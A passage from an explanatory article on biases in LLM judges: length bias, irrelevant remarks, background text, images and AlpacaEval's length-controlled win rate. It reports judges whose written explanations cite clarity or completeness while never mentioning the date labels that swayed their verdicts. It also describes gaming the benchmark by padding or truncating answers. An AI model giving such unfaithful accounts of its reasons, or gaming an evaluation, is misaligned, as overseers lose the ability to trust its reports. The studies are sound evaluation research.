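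Zhou and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were generally less biased than judges without advanced reasoning. But the models also differ in training and size, so reasoning may not explain the difference in bias. Length was still one of the three most persistent biases across all the LLM judges, along with position and attractive presentation.

Asking an ordinary model to write out an analysis first is a simpler form of reasoning, and its effects are mixed. In Soumik's tests, a step-by-step prompt was the best single strategy on LLMBar for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with accuracies of 87.0%, 76.4% and 70.5%. But on expansion pairs, the same kind of prompt moved Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o towards the longer answer. Both results would be expected if writing an analysis raises k without lowering b. The analysis helps when one answer is better, but when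 the content is equal, the judge may credit the longer answer for its extra elaboration.

Reasoning also doesn't seem to prevent overcorrection. Two of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested always reason internally, and the researchers set them to low effort. All five of the 2026 judges still punished padding on the better answer. Only three of the eight typed decision models, which write nothing before the verdict, showed this bias. The two groups differ in more than the written explanation, though, and Lukassen and colleagues caution that other reasoning settings might change the results. By contrast, claims about majority opinion swayed the two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B far more than Qwen3.8-27B itself.

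### What a judge's explanation leaves out

Experiments with other irrelevant cues suggest that it is unsafe to conclude that length played no part in a verdict just because the judge's explanation discusses accuracy and clarity but never mentions length.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added invented labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Neither judge ever mentioned the labels when explaining its choices, and both cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

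The format of the reply partly explains this. The prompt asks for the verdict before the reason, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the verdict. Reasoning that comes before the verdict can affect it, but may still be incomplete. *The Silent Judge* cites earlier work in which reasoning models followed hints in a prompt but rarely acknowledged them.

A judge that mentions a cue can still be swayed by it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B referred to the dates in 57% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 46%, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 32 and 37 percentage points, respectively. On pairs of short stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, though it never mentioned the dates. Ye and colleagues had already found both patterns in CALM. Judges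 openly praised answers for citations that were fake, but their explanations showed no sign of other biases.

Bayes' rule shows how little silence can prove. Starting from some odds that length affected a verdict, an explanation that doesn't mention length changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(silent | length mattered) / P(silent | length did not matter)

If a judge never mentions length in its reasoning, its silence is equally likely whether or not length affected the verdict, so the odds that it did stay the same. Silence would still leave considerable doubt if the judge mentioned length in 57% of the verdicts that length affected and in none of the others. It would multiply the odds by 0.43, lowering an initial probability of 50% only to 30%.

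These studies tested labels, and the influence of length is probably harder to detect in a judge's explanation. A judge has few good reasons to prefer an answer because of its date, but it can justify preferring a long answer by calling it thorough, as GPT-3.5 did when it described a padded answer as more detailed. Many judging prompts also tell the judge not to consider length, which may discourage it from mentioning length without preventing length from affecting the verdict.

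Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that wordiness and a confident tone changed both the verdicts and the explanations of LLM judges, even when the underlying summaries were identical. They propose having the judge first write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the source. The judge can't edit these notes afterwards. It scores the summaries from the notes alone, then ranks them by score. Judges using this method were markedly less sensitive to irrelevant cues than judges asked for a verdict directly. Fixing the notes in advance makes it harder for the judge to invent a justification later, but the notes could still favour a longer summary if the judge finds more in it to cite.

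## How far do irrelevant statements and surrounding material change verdicts?

The effect depends on what the irrelevant material is and where it appears. A remark about an assistant's taste in food changes 1 to 7 in 100 of the 2026 judges' verdicts, beyond those that change by chance. Unrelated background text leaves the accuracy of most safety judges almost unchanged. But an accompanying image changes about a fifth of a judge's labels, even when the judge is told to ignore it. Newer judges tend to be less affected by remarks and images, though there are clear exceptions.

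### Remarks about an assistant

CoBBLEr, the 2023 benchmark in which 16 models judged one another's answers, included an early test of irrelevant statements. Koo and colleagues called the two competing models System Star and System Square and added a sentence such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples" to the judge's instructions. The distraction score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the system named in that sentence. Random choice gives 0.25, which implies that a pair counted only if the judge picked that system in both answer orders.

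| Size of judge | Distraction score of each judge | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion parameters (including GPT-4) | GPT-4 0.00, ChatGPT 0.06, InstructGPT 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 40 to 70 billion | LLaMA 0.01, Llama 2 0.03, Cohere 0.14, Falcon 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 12 to 13 billion | Vicuna 0.78, Alpaca 0.81, OpenAssistant 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion | Mistral 0.02, Koala 0.10, Baize 0.24, WizardLM 0.27, OLMo 0.46, MPT 0.52 | 0.27 |

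Size alone does not explain these scores. The judges with 12 to 13 billion parameters did much worse than those with 7 billion, and Mistral, one of the smallest, did almost as well as GPT-4. ChatGPT scored 0.06 and InstructGPT scored 0.54, although Koo and colleagues list them at the same size, so training probably matters more here.

Some of the low scores are also hard to interpret. LLaMA, Llama 2, Koala and OLMo often failed to give a valid verdict, and Koo and colleagues suggest this is why these models' results look abnormal. The score counts only choices in favour of the named system, so a judge that avoided that system because of the remark would seem undistracted. Human raters scored 0.35 on a sample of 750 pairs, so a judge slightly above 0.25 is not necessarily more distractible than a person.

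### The pasta remark, from 2024 to 2026

In CALM's original 2024 results, the remark about pasta accounted for about 13 percentage points of GPT-4-Turbo's changed verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test on all 439 questions, once with the remark about each assistant, for 878 prompts per judge. The table shows how many verdicts each judge kept after the remark, how many it repeated on an identical prompt, and the excess with its 95% interval.

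| Judge | Verdicts kept after the remark | Verdicts repeated on the same prompt | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 96% | 4 (2 to 6) |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 95% | 5 (3 to 7) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 98% | 1 (−1 to 2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94% | 96% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 97% | 7 (5 to 10) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 91% | 1 (−2 to 4) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 91% | 4 (1 to 7) |

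The remark had little effect on most of the 2026 judges, and no detectable effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Qwen3.8-27B. The five newer judges have a median excess of 2 points, compared with 4 and 5 for the two older ones. The interval for GPT-6.1 Sol lies entirely below that for GPT-4o, so the improvement between these two OpenAI models is probably real.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only one of the seven judges that counts as biased under the 5-point threshold, and its excess is higher than that of either older judge. Yet it tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the most accurate judge on the unedited questions, at 80%, and swapping the two answers had almost no effect on it. A judge can therefore be accurate and resist position bias but still be swayed by an irrelevant remark. Reasoning does not explain the exception, because the two judges that always reason, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are at opposite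 ends of the range.

As a control for their tests of social bias, Lukassen and colleagues added a note that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer. For Gemini, this note had an excess of only 2 points, compared with 7 for the pasta remark, so mentioning one assistant is not enough to cause the larger effect. The pasta remark is longer and has a different subject, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and subject.

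#### Smaller decision models

The typed decision models in the same study allow a rough comparison by size. Five of the eight are built on Qwen models, and four of those have known sizes. The two with 4 billion parameters, Kev and Tev1, had excesses of 6 and 5 points, while the two with 27 billion, Perplexity Decider and Clef, had excesses of 2 and 1. All four repeated nearly all their verdicts on identical prompts, so noise can't explain the gap.

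The smaller models were also less accurate on the unedited questions, at 65% and 66%, compared with 75% for both larger ones. They may have had more close calls, which even a weak distraction can reverse. The models also came from four developers, so they differ in more than size.

The pasta remark lowered the average probability that seven of the eight decision models gave to the answer whose author it mentioned, by 0.01 to 0.06. For the eighth, the change was close to zero. This resembles the result of Wang, Lou and colleagues, whose judges mostly avoided an answer after a remark that it would go hiking. CoBBLEr's score would miss this kind of distraction.

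### When a noisy judge looks distractible

The pasta remark had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B and a much larger one on Gemini 3.8 Flash, although they had the same robustness rate, each keeping 90% of its verdicts. Each changed about 88 verdicts across 878 prompts, but if they had received the original prompts again instead, Qwen would have changed about 79 and Gemini only about 26. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept the fewest verdicts of all, at 88%, but the remark added fewer changes to its verdicts than to Gemini's.

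Noise, or random variation in verdicts, is also a fault in a judge, but asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces it. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of a distraction, because the distraction pushes the verdict in the same direction each time.

The same problem affects the comparison of six judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026). Three are diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing it from beginning to end. Casu and colleagues paired each with an ordinary model of similar capability and ran nine of CALM's tests, including distraction and padding, at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives averages over the nine tests, and the last column is consistency minus robustness.

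| Judge | Type | Total parameters | Consistency | Robustness | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | Diffusion | 25 billion | 96.9% | 87.9% | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Ordinary | 25 billion | 95.5% | 87.7% | 7.8 |
| Mercury 2 | Diffusion | Not published | 93.1% | 86.8% | 6.3 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Diffusion | 100 billion | 91.0% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Ordinary | 120 billion | 90.1% | 84.0% | 6.1 |
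| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ordinary | Not published | 80.7% | 74.2% | 6.5 |

After subtracting the reversals that occur when nothing has changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a smaller excess of reversed verdicts than DiffusionGemma. Its raw robustness is by far the lowest, almost 14 points below DiffusionGemma's, but it often contradicted itself on identical prompts, reversing 116 of 438 verdicts in one repeated set.

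Cues seem to affect Claude Haiku 4.5 and DiffusionGemma about equally, and most of the gap in robustness seems to be noise. The excess understates a cue's effect on a noisy judge. If random changes and changes caused by the cue are independent, dividing the excess by 2c − 1, where c is the consistency rate, corrects for this. The corrected effect is about 11 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for DiffusionGemma.

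After the irrelevant remark, the diffusion judges kept on average 3.5 percentage points more of their verdicts than the ordinary judges. But they also repeated 8.1 points more of their verdicts on identical prompts. Subtracting the rate at which verdicts changed on identical prompts from the rate after the remark reverses the comparison, with the diffusion judges' excess 4.6 points larger. Some of this reversal probably comes from noise in Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, so it is weak evidence that diffusion models are easier to distract.

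Whether larger judges did better also depends on the measure. The two judges with 25 billion parameters had the highest robustness, but also a larger excess than the two with at least 100 billion. These averages reflect other cues more than distraction, though. Fake citations and emotional rewrites swayed the six judges most, with average robustness of 71% and 72%, compared with at least 82% on every other test.

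### Unrelated background text

A judge often receives background material along with the text it assesses, such as definitions, search results or earlier conversation. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested what happens when this material belongs to a different case. The 13 judges decided whether a user's request to a chatbot was safe or unsafe. They ranged from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were specially trained to judge safety.

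One dataset, NovelPrompts, contains 194 requests in English that mention slang or events from after July 2024, which many of the judges were unlikely to know. For example, one user asks why people online keep telling others to "learn Chinese". The accompanying explanation is that sports fans say this to underperforming players, implying that they may have to play in China. To test irrelevant context, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that a judge received the explanation for another request. A second dataset has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge.

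Alloula and colleagues report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a judge catches most unsafe requests and raises few false alarms. The correct explanations raised F1 on NovelPrompts by 0.06 on average, an increase of about 10%. The shuffled explanations did not notably lower F1 for most judges on either dataset. On NovelPrompts, judges therefore made some use of relevant text without losing accuracy to irrelevant text. This is better evidence of robustness than stable scores alone.

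The multilingual requests provide weaker evidence. Even the correct explanations didn't consistently help there, perhaps because most judges could already interpret the expressions. A judge that doesn't need the explanation can do well while ignoring all the background text.

Individual verdicts can also change while F1 stays the same. If unrelated text makes a judge miss five unsafe requests it used to catch and catch five others it used to miss, ten verdicts have changed but F1 has not. When judges received extra context, they kept more than 70% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests and changed about twice as many on NovelPrompts. Alloula and colleagues noticed some variation between runs even at a temperature of 0, but they do not subtract the verdicts that change when a judge is simply run again. The effect of the unrelated text on individual verdicts is therefore uncertain.

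Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words. This suggests that added text has more influence when the judge is unsure, as with close calls in pairwise judging. Nemotron Safety Guard, a specialised judge with 8 billion parameters, changed its verdicts the most with both relevant and irrelevant context, on both datasets. It seems to react to extra text in general rather than to useful information.

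Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between judges' accuracy and their sensitivity to context, but with only 13 judges they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Judges may also appear robust partly because they are rigid. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" in the instructions, judges changed only 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests on average, although the new definitions required changes to more than 15%. A judge that relies largely on what it learned in training will resist irrelevant text, but it may also disregard instructions it should follow.

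### Images that the judge should ignore

Images had a larger effect on individual verdicts. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models, which can read text and images, on a task where only the text matters. The test, MIST, has 200 sentences, each with a phrase that can be literal or figurative. For example, "kicked the bucket" is figurative in a sentence about a man who dies and literal in one about a woman who spills water.

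The judge labels the phrase on a four-point scale from fully figurative to fully literal. It does this three times, once with the sentence alone, once with an added image that matches the phrase's meaning in the sentence, and once with a misleading image that shows the other meaning. In the main version of the test, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the image, so all three labels should be the same. The judge is labelling a phrase rather than comparing two answers, but the test still shows whether irrelevant material changes its verdict.

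#### Comparison with human panels

Two panels of three people labelled the sentences, with 100 sentences per panel. One panel knew the design of the study, and the other had only the guidelines. Agreement within the panels was moderate, with Fleiss' kappas (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.65 and 0.57.

Omar and colleagues used these labels in the alternative annotator test to see whether a judge could replace a human annotator. A judge passes if it agrees with a panel at least as well as one of the panel's own members does, with some allowance because the judge costs less. No judge passed against the informed panel. Two passed against the other panel with the allowance meant for that kind of annotator, and seven passed with a larger one.

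The table shows the percentage of labels that changed when the researchers added an image. As a baseline, they kept the image and removed the paragraph that tells the judge to ignore it. The last column subtracts this baseline from the result for the matching image.

| Judge | Ever passed the human comparison | Matching image added | Misleading image added | Instruction removed | Matching image minus baseline |
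|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes | 10.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Yes | 14.5 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 16.6 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 17.9 | 19.2 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | No | 18.5 | 17.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 20.0 | 18.5 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
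| InternVL3.5-30B | No | 20.9 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Yes | 21.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Kimi-VL | No | 28.5 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 30.1 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | No | 42.2 | 39.6 | 29.3 | 12.9 |
| Average | | 20.5 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 8.9 |

Contrary to what Omar and colleagues expected, the images did not shift the labels towards the meaning they show. Matching and misleading images changed about the same number of labels. When a judge gave different labels with the two images, only 37% of the differences went towards the meaning in the image. Most of the changes were also small. Among the seven judges that had passed the human comparison, 71% of the changes did not switch the label between figurative and literal.

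Adding an image barely changed accuracy. Judges agreed with the majority of the human panel on 54.4% of labels without an image, 53.7% with a matching image and 54.7% with a misleading one. As with the safety judges, individual verdicts did change, but new errors and corrections cancelled out in the average.

#### The baseline and its limits

The baseline matters because a judge that changes many labels after any small edit will also change many after someone adds an image. Repeat consistency matters for remarks for the same reason, but it measures the judge's randomness. Omar and colleagues removed most of that randomness by making the judges always choose the most likely output, so their baseline measures sensitivity to wording.

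The comparison with the text-only version may also combine the effect of adding an image with the effect of adding an instruction to ignore it. Each judge labelled a sentence without an image only once per prompt, probably without that instruction. But Omar and colleagues saw the same pattern with prompts that never mention the image, so the instruction cannot be the whole cause.

There is no such baseline for people because no annotator labelled the same sentence twice, so it is unclear how often a person would change a label with or without an image. Members of the uninformed panel agreed with each other somewhat less on sentences with misleading images (0.52 against 0.62), but with 50 sentences of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

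#### Newer and larger vision-language judges

The newest proprietary models changed the fewest labels. GPT-5.2 changed fewer than GPT-4o, both in total and after subtracting the baseline. When a matching image appeared, the six judges that never passed the human comparison changed 25.8% of their labels, compared with 15.9% for the seven that had passed.

The trend is less clear within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 30.1% of its labels, compared with 42.2% for its predecessor of the same size. But removing the instruction also changed far fewer of the newer model's labels, and subtracting that effect leaves it slightly higher, at 14.9 points compared with 12.9. It seems to have become steadier in general without becoming better at ignoring images. The three larger and newer Qwen models range from 7.0 to 12.1 points. Qwen3.6-27B is the highest of these, above the earlier Qwen3-VL-32B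 at 9.5.

### From planted remarks to long documents and agent logs

The pasta remark is short, separate from the answers and obviously unrelated to them, unlike most of the irrelevant material that judges see in practice. A judge assessing an AI agent's work may have to read hundreds of steps, including error messages, abandoned attempts and files that the agent opened but did not need. Because all of this concerns the task, the judge has to work out which parts bear on whether the agent succeeded, and the pasta remark hardly tests that ability.

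Results for other cues suggest that a judge barely affected by the pasta remark can still be strongly affected by text that seems relevant. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, the pasta remark had an excess of 1 to 7 points for the 2026 LLM judges, while an invented citation attached to the better answer had an excess of 26 to 35 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the excess was 1 point with the remark and 29 with the citation. Some of the citation's effect may be justified, because a false source is a reason to trust an answer less and the judges may have detected that some of the citations were implausible.

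Lukassen and colleagues also cite an earlier test of Jev, a typed decision model. Adding two unrelated sentences around the question changed 4.6% of its decisions, while adding an observer's opinion at the end of the input changed 12.1%.

MIST is closer to practical use in one respect, because its images relate to the phrase that the judge has to label. This might explain why images changed labels more often than the pasta remark changed verdicts. But the two experiments also differ in task, judges and baseline, and MIST has no condition with an unrelated image. Adding one would help show whether the effect depends on the image being related to the phrase.

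The evidence on long inputs is less direct. Alloula and colleagues list a 2026 benchmark for judging long outputs among those on which LLM judges do surprisingly poorly. They also cite a 2025 benchmark that had judges assess answers using supplied context, on which the best judge, OpenAI's o1, was only about 55% accurate. Both findings are about accuracy, and a judge can do badly on a long document because it misses the important passage, even if the irrelevant passages never sway it.

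To measure how much irrelevant steps in agent logs distract a judge, researchers could add more and more of them to logs with known outcomes, without changing the evidence of success or failure. They would also need to send the judge each original log twice, since its verdicts on long inputs may be less consistent even without added steps.

Such a test could find large effects even in judges that resist a single remark. Suppose a log contains 50 irrelevant passages, and each independently reverses a pass-or-fail verdict with a probability of 1%. Allowing for reversals that cancel out, the share of verdicts that end up different is

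(1 − 0.98⁵⁰) / 2 ≈ 32%

The true share would probably be lower, because distractions tend to reverse the same close calls repeatedly and leave clear cases unchanged. But the effect in a long log could still be much larger than the 1-point excess that GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B had for one sentence about pasta.

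## How do length-controlled win rates work, and do they still fit newer judges?

Benchmark designers can measure the length of every answer, estimate how strongly length affects the judge, and adjust the final scores. The best-known score of this kind is the length-controlled win rate. The adjustment can correct for a judge that favours long or short answers, but someone has to refit it whenever the judge changes. It also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail.

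### AlpacaEval's raw win rate

Researchers developed the correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demonstration. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction. A judge then sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability p that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities as a percentage:

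W = 100 × (1/n) Σ pᵢ

In version 2 of the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. A model that does as well as the baseline scores 50%.

AlpacaEval's designers knew early on that their judges favored longer answers, but they left length uncorrected at first because people favored longer answers too. According to the project's documentation, AlpacaEval's *alpaca eval*, the GPT-4 judge in version 1 preferred the longer answer 68% of the time and human annotators 64%. A copy of the documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* also lists a rule that always picks the longer answer, which matched the majority of human annotators in 62.2% of cases. A single annotator matched the majority of the others in 65.7%.

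That became a problem once developers competed for places on the leaderboard, because a model could gain by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by adding one sentence to the baseline model's prompt. The model won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to "Answer with as much detail as possible", but only 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

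### The regression, term by term

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction x. Because the baseline never changes, the formula simplifies to

P(model wins) = σ[θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψγₓ]

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. It equals 50% when z is zero and rises towards 100% as z grows.

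The first term, θ, is the model's general advantage over the baseline.

In the second term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across the instructions. The tanh function makes the effect of length level off. Its value is 0.76 when the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two, and it never exceeds 1, so making a very long answer even longer barely changes the prediction. The length coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. It is positive if the model wins more often when it writes more and negative if it wins less often.

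The third term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. For example, the baseline might be much stronger at coding than at anything else. The number γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much the model's advantage depends on that difficulty.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set d to zero, which removes the second term, and average the predictions that remain:

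W(LC) = 100 × (1/n) Σ σ(θ + ψγₓ)

As an invented example, suppose the first and third terms add up to 0.2, which we can call the quality term, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Suppose also that there are two judges, one that favours longer answers and one that favours shorter ones.

| | Judge that favours length | Judge that dislikes length |
|---|---|---|
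| Quality term | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Length coefficient φ | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Length term, φ × tanh(1) | 0.61 | −0.23 |
| Raw rate | σ(0.81) = 69% | σ(−0.03) = 49% |
| Corrected rate | σ(0.2) = 55% | σ(0.2) = 55% |

The first judge's raw win rate puts the model well ahead of the baseline, while the second judge's puts it slightly behind. The corrected rate is the same for both judges, so the formula doesn't depend on a judge favoring long answers.

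### Fitting the coefficients

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard. They then keep those values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others.

A developer could exploit a simple version of this method by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters and keeping the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model would lose when its answers were short and do well when the lengths matched, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results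 to the model first and to length second. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

The regression also needs both longer and shorter answers from each model. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the first judge in the example would give a total of 0.81 every time. The data could not show whether that was 0.2 for quality and 0.61 for length, or 0.81 for quality and nothing for length. The penalty on φ would favour the second split, so the corrected rate would stay close to 69%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this problem, and suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers to add the missing variation.

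### Evidence for the correction

The main evidence for the correction is a comparison with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the AlpacaEval and Arena rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. Arena voters may themselves like long answers, so even a perfect match with their ranking would not mean that AlpacaEval was free of length bias. But if the judge had valued length exactly as the voters did, removing the effect of length should have made the match worse.

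Dubois and colleagues also repeated their test on six models with concise and verbose prompts. The table shows how far each win rate moved between the two prompts.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Length-controlled win rate, concise to verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
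| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% |

For the baseline model, the gap between the concise and verbose prompts shrank from 41 percentage points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it fell only from 14 points to 12. By the paper's summary measure, relative variation across prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

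The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The same June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's on average, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model with answers 28% longer than the baseline's fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost 8 places. Proprietary models generally gained, while openly released models trained on preferences lost. This pattern is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that developers of open models had been optimising for the benchmark's bias towards long answers.

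Simpler corrections did not work as well. One averages the win rate on pairs where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on pairs where it is shorter. It correlated at 0.95 with the Arena, and cutting off bad answers raised a model's score by 40.8 points. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It correlated at 0.96, and cutting off bad answers raised the score by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. Both were more sensitive than the regression to prompts for concise or verbose answers.

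A model can still raise its length-controlled win rate somewhat by choosing its length well. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey length limits and varied the limit. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

### When length carries information

The correction assumes that length is a nuisance. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object that judges favour long answers mostly because they contain more information. They hypothesise that an answer's quality depends on the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other things that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually increases with length. They measure it by conditional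 entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction, so repeating a sentence adds little or nothing.

To test the first part, they prompted GPT-4 to write answers that differed in desirability but had about the same information mass. GPT-4 Turbo then compared these with ordinary GPT-4 answers. Answers that were biased, illogical, self-contradictory or offensive won far less than half the time, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Asking for sound logic raised the win rate above 50%. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%.

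For the second part, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary or detailed answers. Both information mass and win rate were lowest for concise answers and highest for detailed ones. The researchers conclude that length affects verdicts mainly through information.

The second experiment cannot establish this by itself, because length and information rose together, so a judge that only counted words would have given the same result. The repeated answers are better evidence, but text pasted three times is unusually obvious padding. GPT-4 Turbo could reject it and still reward padding that reads like an explanation.

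An experiment with human annotators shows how hard the two are to separate. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, where the better text was nearly always the longer one, a group of annotators preferred the better text 70.3% of the time. They later compared the same text with a new, longer alternative, and the figure dropped to 43.7%. If quality and length each add a fixed amount, quality is worth Q and length is worth L, where

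Q + L = 70.3 − 50 = 20.3

Q − L = 43.7 − 50 = −6.3

This gives 7.0 points for quality, 13.3 for length, and a win rate of 57.0% at equal length. The paper warns that the 13.3 points are not necessarily bias, because the longer texts may contain more useful analysis, and writing to a word count may have changed their quality.

The regression has the same problem. It estimates φ from the instructions on which a model wrote more or less than usual relative to the baseline. If the model wrote more where it had more to say, φ includes the value of the extra content, and setting the length term to zero removes that value too. In Lin's exam answers, for example, longer answers to the same question tended to be more complete, so a correction based on that pattern would penalise completeness. But when two models wrote at high effort, the one averaging 234 characters beat the one averaging 538 by 0.055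 of the maximum mark.

### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues propose an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which changes the baseline answer instead of adjusting the score. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, with target lengths of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares a model's answer with the reference from the same length range, so a 550-word answer is compared with the reference of 400–600 words.

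They checked the method against human verdicts, using three sets of GPT-4 answers. The first two came from the concise and detailed prompts. The third came from a prompt they call "quality enhancement", which asked for rich detail, relevance and logic. All figures are win rates.

| Prompt | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
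|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With the usual baseline, the length-controlled win rate differs from the human win rate by 7 to 24 points, while the raw rate differs by only 3 to 5. With matched lengths, the judge and the people differ by about 1 point. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable.

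The raw figures support part of their case. Switching from the concise prompt to the quality prompt raised the win rate by 54 points when the judge chose and by 56 when people did. So on these answers, the judge favored length, or what came with it, no more than people did.

But the large gaps for the length-controlled rate come from an unfair comparison. The rate estimates what the judge would prefer at equal length, while the people in the first column saw answers of unequal length. Compared with their verdicts on answers of matched length, which are a closer equivalent, the rate is off by 5.6 points for the concise prompt, 1.9 for the detailed prompt and 9.5 for quality enhancement. The 9.5-point error is still sizeable, and it puts the model slightly behind the baseline even though people preferred the model. Part of that error may come from the reference answers, which differ between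 the two tests.

Matching also has weaknesses. A 210-word answer and a 390-word answer fall into the same range, although one is nearly twice as long. A model told to write a 900-word reference answer to a simple question may have to pad it, which makes the reference easier to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changing a reference's length can change its quality.

They also used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of the gain from preference training comes from length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models about 40 to 45% longer. The models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, gained 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, and 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. Most of the gain therefore remained when the lengths matched.

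### What the corrected rate estimates
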